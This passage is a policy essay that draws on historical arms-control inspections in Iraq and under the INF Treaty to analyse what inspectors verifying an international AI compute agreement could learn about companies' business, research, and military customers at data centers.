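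Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers could have tried banning the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles. Nobody would then have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, so spies might have been enough to catch a violation, but the ban would have badly hurt the civilian economy. A ban on all large clusters of AI chips would likewise be easier to verify than the example rule, but it would also do serious damage to the civilian economy.

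### Saddam's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and set up a commission called UNSCOM to check. At first Iraq was hiding weapons work. Inspectors learned of most of its biological program only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programs, planning to restart them once international sanctions ended, but it kept blocking inspectors until they left in 1998.

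Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved places that kept Saddam safe, according to Coe and Vaynman. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and an inspection would have shown how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about the weapons could hardly avoid learning about his security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

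Iraq's leaders had good reason to worry about inspections. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had people on the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters, Coe and Vaynman write. In January 1999, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported, citing American officials, that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence. Iraq already suspected this. Its agents had been intercepting the inspectors' calls and faxes, and by early 1998 they knew UNSCOM was cooperating with Israel on intelligence.

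Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be protecting himself. Before the 2003 invasion, the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* described seven years of Iraqi tricks as "all aimed at protecting" the weapons programs. The belief that Iraq still had weapons was mistaken, but it survived the lack of direct evidence because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things.

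A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on why an innocent government might refuse. Suppose an official starts out thinking that Iraq is as likely as not to have weapons, and that if it does, it will block a visit 90% of the time. If an Iraq without weapons would block only 10% of visits, then a blocked visit raises the chance of weapons to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

But if an Iraq without weapons is so afraid of a coup that it would block 80% of visits, the chance rises only to

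0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Concern for his personal safety probably only partly explains how Saddam treated inspectors. Coe and Vaynman reject the view, common after the war, that he wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. They cite research that found no evidence for it and plenty against it. Another article, *Cheater's Dilemma*, emphasizes that a government that has already cheated must decide how much to admit when every admission exposes an earlier lie.

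Iraq's leaders also came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) notes that the United States was the only Security Council member whose official policy was to remove the Iraqi government. A retrospective in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2010) suggests that Saddam thought Washington must know the true state of his programs, and that he may have been waiting for a firm promise to lift sanctions if inspectors found nothing.

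Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had revealed only whether Iraq was complying, Iraq would have accepted them and there would have been no war. This claim goes further than the evidence, since Iraq meant to restart its programs and the United States wanted Saddam gone. They also note that American-led teams searched Iraq thoroughly and at modest cost after the invasion, but by then the government that had feared such a search no longer existed.

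### Moscow says yes

Soviet governments had kept American inspectors off their territory since the start of the Cold War, and the Americans had doubts about inspections too. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would expose more American secrets, though they would also make it harder for the Soviets to hide things.

Talks on intermediate-range missiles began in late 1981, according to Brookings (2016). Satellites could count missile silos, but these missiles had mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States therefore demanded inspections at any missile-related site, at any time. The Soviets refused because they expected inspectors to "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons", including permitted ones.

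The Americans risked little by making this demand as long as Moscow refused. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe at home, expecting the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. This time the Soviets accepted. Coe and Vaynman date the demand to the first round of talks, which ended in 1983. The National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified documents, dates it to March 1987 and reports that Soviet acceptance surprised the Americans. In April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered the US secretary of state more intrusive inspections than Washington was ready for. His chief negotiator remarked that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while the Soviets would let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs.

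American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in American factories about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. They nicknamed the inspection demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because the Soviets could have asked to see the plant where Kellogg's made the cereal. The CIA recommended dropping inspections entirely. Washington settled for visits to listed sites and monitoring at the factory gates in Votkinsk and Magna. Both sides accepted that some violations might go undetected.

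By 1986, Soviet political leaders had become willing to admit foreign inspectors, even if the visits exposed military weakness. At a Politburo meeting that August, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, argued against letting inspectors visit Soviet forces in Europe. He said they would find weak and disorganized divisions and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

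Akhromeyev's worry sounds like the British Admiralty's, but his government judged the danger differently. British ministers thought that exposing their shortages could unsettle the alliances that kept the peace, whereas Gorbachev's circle decided that exposing Soviet disorder would embarrass the generals without changing the military balance. Inspections would also help Gorbachev find out what his own military and arms industry were doing.

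The Soviets also badly wanted the treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report that Gorbachev called the American Pershing II missiles in Europe "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet planners had long doubted that anyone could win a nuclear war in Europe. Their war plans called for troops to advance 150 kilometers a day, but studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not cover even 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Gorbachev accepted both the inspectors and unequal cuts. By the National Security Archive's figures, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846.

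### Politics or fear of spying?

A government may also complain about spying or cheating because it does not want an agreement. Gallagher, who ran the Clinton administration's task force on the test-ban treaty, followed the nuclear test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton in *The Politics of Verification*. Gallagher concludes that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreements. Negotiators had to build a coalition at home as well as reach terms with the other side.

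Daley gives the example of muffling a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but its success depended on the rock, the digging and whatever other traces the test left. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of getting caught. Scientists could narrow this disagreement, but they couldn't say how much risk a government should accept. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, found a similar misuse of technical arguments for political ends in the American-Soviet talks on test limits between 1982 and 1990.

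Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes so much trouble only because inspections are dangerous. If inspections exposed nothing useful to the other side, a government could accept as many as that side's most suspicious politicians wanted, and those politicians would have no reason to object.

This is a good answer to people who sincerely fear cheating, but not to people who want no agreement at all, who can meet every concession with a new demand. The INF talks offer some support for both explanations. The CIA worried about Soviet spying even though President Reagan wanted the treaty, so the worry was not just an excuse for blocking it. But the Soviet position changed because politicians overruled generals, which supports the domestic politics explanation.

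Coe's coauthor Vaynman has since given politics a larger role, arguing in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political upheaval in a rival country can make an agreement more likely. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating. If upheaval makes it less sure, it may risk an agreement, provided the inspections are thorough. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. In September 1987, American officials meeting with Reagan argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Vaynman's account, inspections can still be risky, but political change affects when governments think the risk is worth taking.

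The three disputes are good evidence that governments truly feared spying and sometimes refused inspections because of it, but poor evidence of how often that happened. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of country, and calculate that the arms races involved account for 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but they are few compared with the roughly 225 arms control agreements that Vaynman counts since 1713. In the INF case, the Soviet leadership, the scanning technology and relations between the two countries all changed within a few years, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. The Soviet General Staff's archives are still closed, and Shevardnadze's memoir may be biased because he was a politician describing an argument he won.

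### What made governments more or less willing

The explanation with the strongest support is that governments refused inspectors to protect other secrets kept at the same site, because they often resisted inspection at particular sites rather than everywhere. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits this pattern. Coe and Vaynman point out that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Inspectors at those bases might have learned where to strike in a future war.

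Governments that fear attack or overthrow have more reason to refuse inspectors, because what inspectors learn could help an enemy. In 1963, a secret paper for the US arms control agency concluded that the Soviets' main objection to inspections was that visitors might find targets for a first strike. But the threat of attack can also lead a government to accept inspectors. The Wisconsin Project observed that Saddam Hussein became more interested in inspections as an invasion looked more likely, and he let inspectors return in late 2002.

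Distrust of the inspectors is harder to interpret, because a government that is cheating has good reason to call them spies. Keiger notes that Germany in the 1920s and Iraq in the 1990s both challenged the inspectors' impartiality, and Iraq's complaint was partly true. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, everyone knew that the inspectors worked for the other side, so the hosts relied on escorts, shields and clear written limits, which can make up for some lack of trust.

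Governments often accepted milder inspections before more intrusive ones. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no weapons plants to protect. In September 1986 it agreed in Stockholm, along with 34 other countries, to let foreign officers inspect large military exercises, and Americans visited one near Minsk the following August. It opened missile bases and nuclear test sites to inspectors later. The early visits probably made the later ones less alarming, though relations were improving throughout, which would have helped anyway.

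Finally, a government will accept more exposure if it expects to gain more from the deal. Gorbachev let Americans monitor the gate of a plant that made one of his newest missiles, and in return the United States removed its Pershing II missiles from Europe. Saddam faced demands to open his homes to inspectors, and he doubted that the sanctions would end, whatever the inspectors found.

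## What could an inspector learn about a company's business and research?

Soviet negotiators accepted American inspectors at Votkinsk after the two sides had agreed that the inspectors would see railcars, the outside of a canister and parts of an X-ray. Negotiators would have more levels of access to choose from at an AI data center. Inspectors could stay outside the fence and learn only the site's location and power supply. With more access, they could count the chips, trace the cables between them, measure how heavily the chips are used, tap the traffic passing among them, and read the records of each workload. The deepest access would include the code, the training data and the model weights.

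Going deeper always tells inspectors more, but some steps help a lot with the compliance check and expose little, while others do the reverse.

### At the fence

A site's power supply limits how fast it can train a model. A training run that takes a week at a 500-megawatt site would take about two years at a 5-megawatt site with the same kind of chips. Inspectors who know how much power each site has can therefore ignore some small sites, but they can't tell from that alone whether a large site has broken the rule.

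Rivals can often estimate this much without a visit. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling units, and estimated how much heat the units could remove. Since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, they could then estimate that four buildings had 286 megawatts available for computing. They left out a zone of nearly identical buildings because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Vapor above one tower and colored ghosting in an image of the fans suggested that the site was running.

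Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from the dates when the buildings started operating and estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips went into use four months after they were sold. They concluded that three of the buildings were running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

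Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry also estimates a capital cost of $6.4 billion and forecasts that the site's computing capacity will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028. An inspector at the fence might improve on these estimates by seeing the electricity contract and the size of the substation. The contract gives the price of electricity and the substation's size hints at how far the owner plans to expand, both of which a competitor would like to know.

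### Counting chips and tracing cables

Counting the chips inside the building would replace that wide range with a single number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an alternative in which newly made chips would report their own location, determined by timing messages to and from servers in known places. This kind of attestation (a signed statement from the hardware) needs no visit and might reveal only the chip's general area, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

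Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate the most computation it could have done since their last visit, but they can't tell what the site used the chips for.

The chip count would reveal more about China than about the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's total. Inspections across China would provide one and show how many working chips Huawei has delivered under American export controls. Serial numbers might also help investigators trace how restricted Nvidia chips reached China. A Chinese company with such chips would have a reason to keep inspectors out even if all its training runs were legal.

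The cables matter because thousands of chips can work on one training run only if they constantly exchange updates to the model. Answering customers' questions takes much less communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical limit based on this difference. An operator could, for example, connect 128 chips to one another with fast links but give the group an outside link that is fast enough for the text of answers and too slow for training updates. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing any code.

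Inspectors would learn something about how the operator builds its network, which affects how efficiently a large cluster trains. They would not need to know who the customers are or what they ask. However, the limit on fast links suits only halls that never host large training runs. The example rule permits such runs, so companies would want to keep fast links in at least some halls.

A cheating developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of about 5,000 chips and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. That would expose many more companies to inspection, including some that have never trained a leading model.

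### Watching the chips work

Meters can show how much power a hall uses from minute to minute, and the operator's own software can show how busy each chip is. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips working in step for days, while demand from customers rises and falls with their working hours, so these readings give inspectors their first evidence of how a company uses its chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a government trying to disguise a training run. They think the method might work better if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn what each kind of workload looks like on the meter.

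The same readings contain a lot of business information. Suppose a company rents out 100,000 chips and a third of them sit idle every weekend. A competitor who knew this could guess that the company was short of customers, and a large customer could use it to demand a discount. If the chips are always in use, the company may soon have to turn customers away. Sudden drops in the readings show outages, which a company might prefer to explain to its customers itself. At a site full of Huawei chips, evidence of frequent failures would also be useful to Nvidia and to the American officials who set export controls.

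A rival laboratory would look for signs of research. A burst of short jobs on a few hundred chips probably means researchers are trying out ideas. If a months-long run then starts on most of the site, they may have settled on a design. The readings might give competitors weeks or months of warning about a new model, though they wouldn't reveal its design.

Inspectors would learn more from network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips. In Baker and colleagues' design, both sides would vet the taps, and a confidential analysis would compare the traffic with the workload the company had declared. The volume and timing of the traffic show which chips are working together, so inspectors could see that 20,000 apparently separate chips were training one model. An engineer could also use the traffic pattern to work out how the developer divides a model among its chips.

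The contents of the traffic are far more sensitive than its pattern. During training, the chips send one another parts of the model and changes to it. When the model answers customers, the traffic may include their questions and documents. A tap that stored all the traffic could give inspectors much of what they would get from the company's files.

### Reading the records

Workload records show who ran each job, when it started and ended, how many chips it used and which program it ran, so inspectors no longer have to guess from power and traffic. An operator could use the records to list what its chips did, let inspectors verify the list, and then show that the unexplained chip time is too short for an illegal run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

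Inspectors can verify an entry in the records by rerunning part of the job, but their computer then needs the job's code, its data and a saved copy of the model from partway through training. These can include the company's most closely guarded secrets.

Even without the code, the records would show who a cloud company's customers are, which ones are growing or cutting back, and which have just reserved thousands of chips. Some customers would be other AI developers or government agencies. A hospital or bank might accept that the operator knows about its computing jobs but object to foreign inspectors reading the customer list.

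Job names alone in a research company's records might show which methods its researchers tried, which they dropped after a day and which they kept scaling up. Competitors who saw the records would also learn about the failures and could avoid repeating them.

Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues include interviews among their six ways of verifying an agreement because interviews are simple and have precedents. But an engineer who knows enough to rule out a secret training run probably also knows the results of recent experiments, and a company can't shield that knowledge in an interview the way it can cover sensitive equipment.

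### Code, data and weights

If inspectors have the code, they can confirm that a program is a training run and work out how much computation it should need. With the finished weights, they can test the model directly. This would help most with an agreement that restricts what models can do or how developers may train them. Inspectors enforcing the example rule would have little reason to take the weights away with them.

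A company would lose the most if an inspector gained access to its code, training data or model weights. The code contains its training methods in a form that another company's engineers could read and run. The data shows which sources the company bought, collected or created, and might interest publishers who suspect it of copying their work. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

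Training logs are also sensitive because they show how well a run is going. The usual measure is pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage. An inspector who saw the loss could therefore learn something about the quality of a model that nobody outside the company had used.

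### What ninety busy days would tell a rival

Suppose an inspection report says only that a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second, and that all of them were busy for 90 days. Busy chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so a rival has to guess how close they came to their top speed. Forty percent is a reasonable guess. Meta reported 38% to 43% in its 2024 paper on training the Llama 3 models. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the site performed about

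100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 calculations.

At 30% of top speed the total would be 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10^26. Many chips can also calculate about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so a rival who guessed the wrong precision could be off by another factor of two.

Even so, the rival learns that the site could have completed a run well above the example rule's assumed threshold of 10^26. If the company declared no such run, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing.

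But an inspector couldn't tell from the total whether there was one big run. At this speed, a run of 10^26 calculations takes 29 days, so the site could have finished three of them one after another, or hundreds of small experiments. It could also have spent the time serving customers, producing about three trillion answers at Ostrovsky's figure of 10^14 calculations each. A rival who knew roughly how many customers the company had could judge whether that many answers was plausible.

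Nor does the total reveal the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is that

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 104 trillion tokens of data would need about 3.1 × 10^26 calculations, and so would one with 2 trillion weights and 26 trillion tokens. The larger model would cost much more to run, so the difference matters to a competitor. (In models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula counts only those.)

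The rival would know least about how good the model is. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, show how much this can affect a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902.

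Better methods also let developers do more with less computation. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations each to train, including some of the most capable models anywhere. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A site that performed 3.1 × 10^26 calculations might therefore have trained either three strong models or one mediocre one.

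This is a problem for the example rule, because a threshold of 10^26 would miss many important runs. backslashN (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the news was bad for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold, since McCandlish had said "most".

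McCandlish said that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 calculations for regulating large developers. Under an inspection agreement, a lower threshold would also expose more of a company's work. The 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 40% of top speed, a run of 10^26 calculations takes about 69 million of them. To rule out a secret run of that size, the operator would have to account for the other 147 million, or 68% of the total. A run of 10^25 takes only 6.9 million, so the operator would have to account for 97%.

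Even these percentages are too low if a developer can combine unexplained hours from several sites into one run. A stricter rule would leave a company less able to keep its ordinary business private.

### What companies already publish

Some of this information is already public because investors want it. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, said in its 2025 prospectus that it ran more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers, and that Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue the year before. An inspector might need to count the chips and see the customer list to learn as much about a private company.

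Filings can even reveal something about a company's research. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, partly "based on what we expect from future models". Competitors could take that as a sign that the company expected its next models to be a large advance. Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, so it doesn't have to tell investors as much. Inspectors would therefore probably learn more from a chip count at Horinger than from one at a CoreWeave site.

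AI companies have also begun to publish figures they used to guard. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses from GPT-3.5 onward and proposed using loss to set shared limits on AI development. He admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Two weeks later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve and noted that laboratories rarely share such data.

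Anthropic published a loss curve that included three of its unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An inspector who learned this a week before publication would have known a closely held industry secret.

Neither company revealed everything behind its numbers. Each measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their values, as oaoage explains. A curve shows that a company has improved, but not how. The companies also chose what to publish and when, a choice they would lose if inspectors were reading their logs.

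Still, the disclosures show that companies will share valuable information in exchange for something they want. McCandlish also acknowledged that revealing how much computation Anthropic uses would put it at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

### What they still hold back

The best recent evidence of what an AI company most wants to hide comes from an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews.

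METR saw far more than a power meter could measure. Its list of the data, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computation used for each, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, or details of the bottlenecks and forecasts.

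These redactions suggest that Anthropic worries more about competitors learning what works than about them finding out how many chips it has. A competitor that knew which bottleneck Anthropic had just overcome could put its own researchers on the same problem. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic alone decided what to redact and outsiders can't check how valuable each item was. A company might also redact figures because they would embarrass it or alarm regulators.

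How Anthropic divides its compute also seems to be a delicate subject. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public a snapshot of the allocation, but METR did not verify the figures. Midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

Anthropic let METR's evaluators study the material for eleven weeks and objected only to publication. An international inspectorate might get similar access if it reported only whether a company was complying. But METR was invited, and Anthropic had the final say over the redactions. A rival government would not accept a report from which the inspected company could remove the evidence.

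After the evaluation ended, the evaluators also remembered what they had learned. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which that person declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. An inspector could just as easily get a job offer from one of the company's competitors.

### Capability that leaks without a visit

Rivals can also learn about a company's research when employees change jobs or private conversations leak. A recently leaked transcript of remarks by Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, covered the company's computing infrastructure, how it trains models, and Huawei's hardware. The remarks were specific enough for Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* to check several of the technical claims against public disclosures and industry reports. An inspector might have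 needed access to workload records, or a long interview, to learn the same things.

A competitor can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer never sees the original weights or code, and doesn't need to know where the data center is. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

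How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is uncertain. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The US government is trying to hold back China's progress, so it has an interest in explaining that progress as copying. But nobody in the dispute doubts that a developer can improve its model through distillation, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

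If a company already sells access to a model, banning inspectors from its data centers will not stop rivals from copying some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. A thief who took the weights would get more, because they would have the original model rather than an imitation. They could also run it without paying the company or obeying its restrictions.

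Outsiders also can't distill a model until the company gives them access to it. Nobody outside Anthropic could query its November model when Kaplan published the model's loss. An inspector reading the training logs could have watched that loss fall during the run.

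## What could an inspector learn about military and intelligence work?

Armies and intelligence agencies buy computing from some of the same companies that serve commercial customers. An inspector might find their computing jobs in a cloud company's workload records, or notice a locked room that staff won't explain. How much the inspector would learn from either depends on what the military customer shares with other customers. They may share a building, the chips inside it, or only a model that runs for the military on separate chips elsewhere. Sometimes the only connection is that a site's owner also has a defense contract.

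### Who shares hardware with the Pentagon

The Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI. These are four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. In May 2026, the same four, along with OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Pentagon says that over 1.3 million of its personnel used its own AI platform in five months.

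The contracts don't show which customers' jobs run alongside each other. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the rules on that in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). It sorts military information into levels and sets different conditions for each.

| Level | Information | Can commercial customers use the same hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, without special controls | Yes |
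| 4 | Unclassified but controlled | Yes, with strong separation by software |
| 5 | Controlled information and unclassified national security systems | No, though the guide is inconsistent |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | No |

One passage of the guide allows separation by software at Level 5. Another requires separate hardware, and DISA has marked that passage as under review. Microsoft tells its customers that separate hardware is required.

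Below Level 6, the guide's separation rules don't depend on who else is in the building. Military-only hardware can be in a commercial data center if it has its own cage or room, or at least locked cabinets with fixed sides. Secret work needs a facility approved for classified information, and its hardware must be a closed system. An inspector at an American site might therefore find routine military jobs running on the same chips as a retailer's, and more sensitive ones on separate, locked-up hardware in the same building.

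In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe repeat their argument that military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. They are right about the models, but the racks are easier to tell apart because the Pentagon's security rules already keep Secret work on separate hardware. An escort could therefore show inspectors where the military area begins without telling them what happens inside.

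DISA's guide does not cover anything above Secret, which leaves out much intelligence work. RUSI notes that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where they run each job. In July 2026, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had not told Congress or the public how it uses these AI tools. Outsiders cannot tell what share of a large commercial site serves the military.

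The military customer might not belong to the host state. Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI model, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025. Before then, inspectors visiting a Dutch data center could have come across Israeli intelligence work that the Dutch government may not have known about.

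### One model, two customers

The same AI model can serve both commercial and national security customers, even if they never share a chip. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put Claude in a Top Secret environment for the US nuclear weapons agency to test. The next year it introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the US military has also run Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence functions.

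Someone who copied the weights of the commercial Claude would learn nothing about any particular operation. But they could test the model in private until they found inputs that mislead it, and some of those inputs would probably also mislead a military version. A rival can already search for such inputs using the public product, but the company may notice.

Two users of the same model may have no contact with each other. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military intelligence tool from Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. An inspector touring Meta's data centers would have found no evidence of the project.

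### What contract notices say about China

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 notices of AI contracts that China's armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were the leading winners, but most suppliers with more than one contract came from outside the traditional defense industry. In 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and its affiliates.

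These records are good evidence that the armed forces buy from commercial firms and use their models, but we can't infer much from them about whether military work runs in shared data centers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor can download a model and run it on the army's own computers without DeepSeek's help. The armed forces are also unlikely to publish their most sensitive contracts.

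American claims about whole companies are even less informative about particular buildings. In January 2025 the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies, which Tencent called a mistake. Even if the Pentagon is right, the listing doesn't identify any site where Tencent runs military jobs.

Chinese officials can read the Pentagon's rules for sharing hardware without visiting the United States. American inspectors in China would learn both how China shares hardware and where it does so, so they would probably learn more from the same tour.

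### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and its contractors.

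In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had acted after Anthropic refused to relax the limits in its contract. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

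If an American supplier's influence can count as a security risk, a Chinese inspector's surely would. But this concern applies more to some kinds of inspection than to others. The government worried about what Anthropic might do to the models, and an inspector who counts chips or reads a power meter can't do anything to them. Some proposed monitoring devices could, such as the secure processor Scher and Thiergart describe, which would be attached to an AI chip and could control which other chips that chip communicates with. The Pentagon would have obvious reasons to refuse such a device on its own hardware if a rival had helped design it.

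The Pentagon's actions may also not have been purely about security. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after announcing the designation. It then signed agreements with eight other companies, at least some of which can also influence the models they supply. Anthropic's conditions probably mattered to the Pentagon at least as much as its technical influence.

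### Computing held in reserve

In a crisis, a government could take over computing that normally serves businesses. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of commercial ones, and China's 2010 mobilization law lets the state requisition civilian property. Satellite images can give a rough idea of how much computing a site has, but not of how much the military could use at short notice.

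Delays might occur in meeting DISA's conditions. The agency counts hardware in a commercial building as part of the Pentagon's own protected space only if it has a connection to the defense network, dedicated management systems, controlled entry, cameras and alarms. An inspector who saw an empty cage with the network connection already installed would learn that the military planned to expand there, and could roughly estimate the size of the expansion from the floor space.

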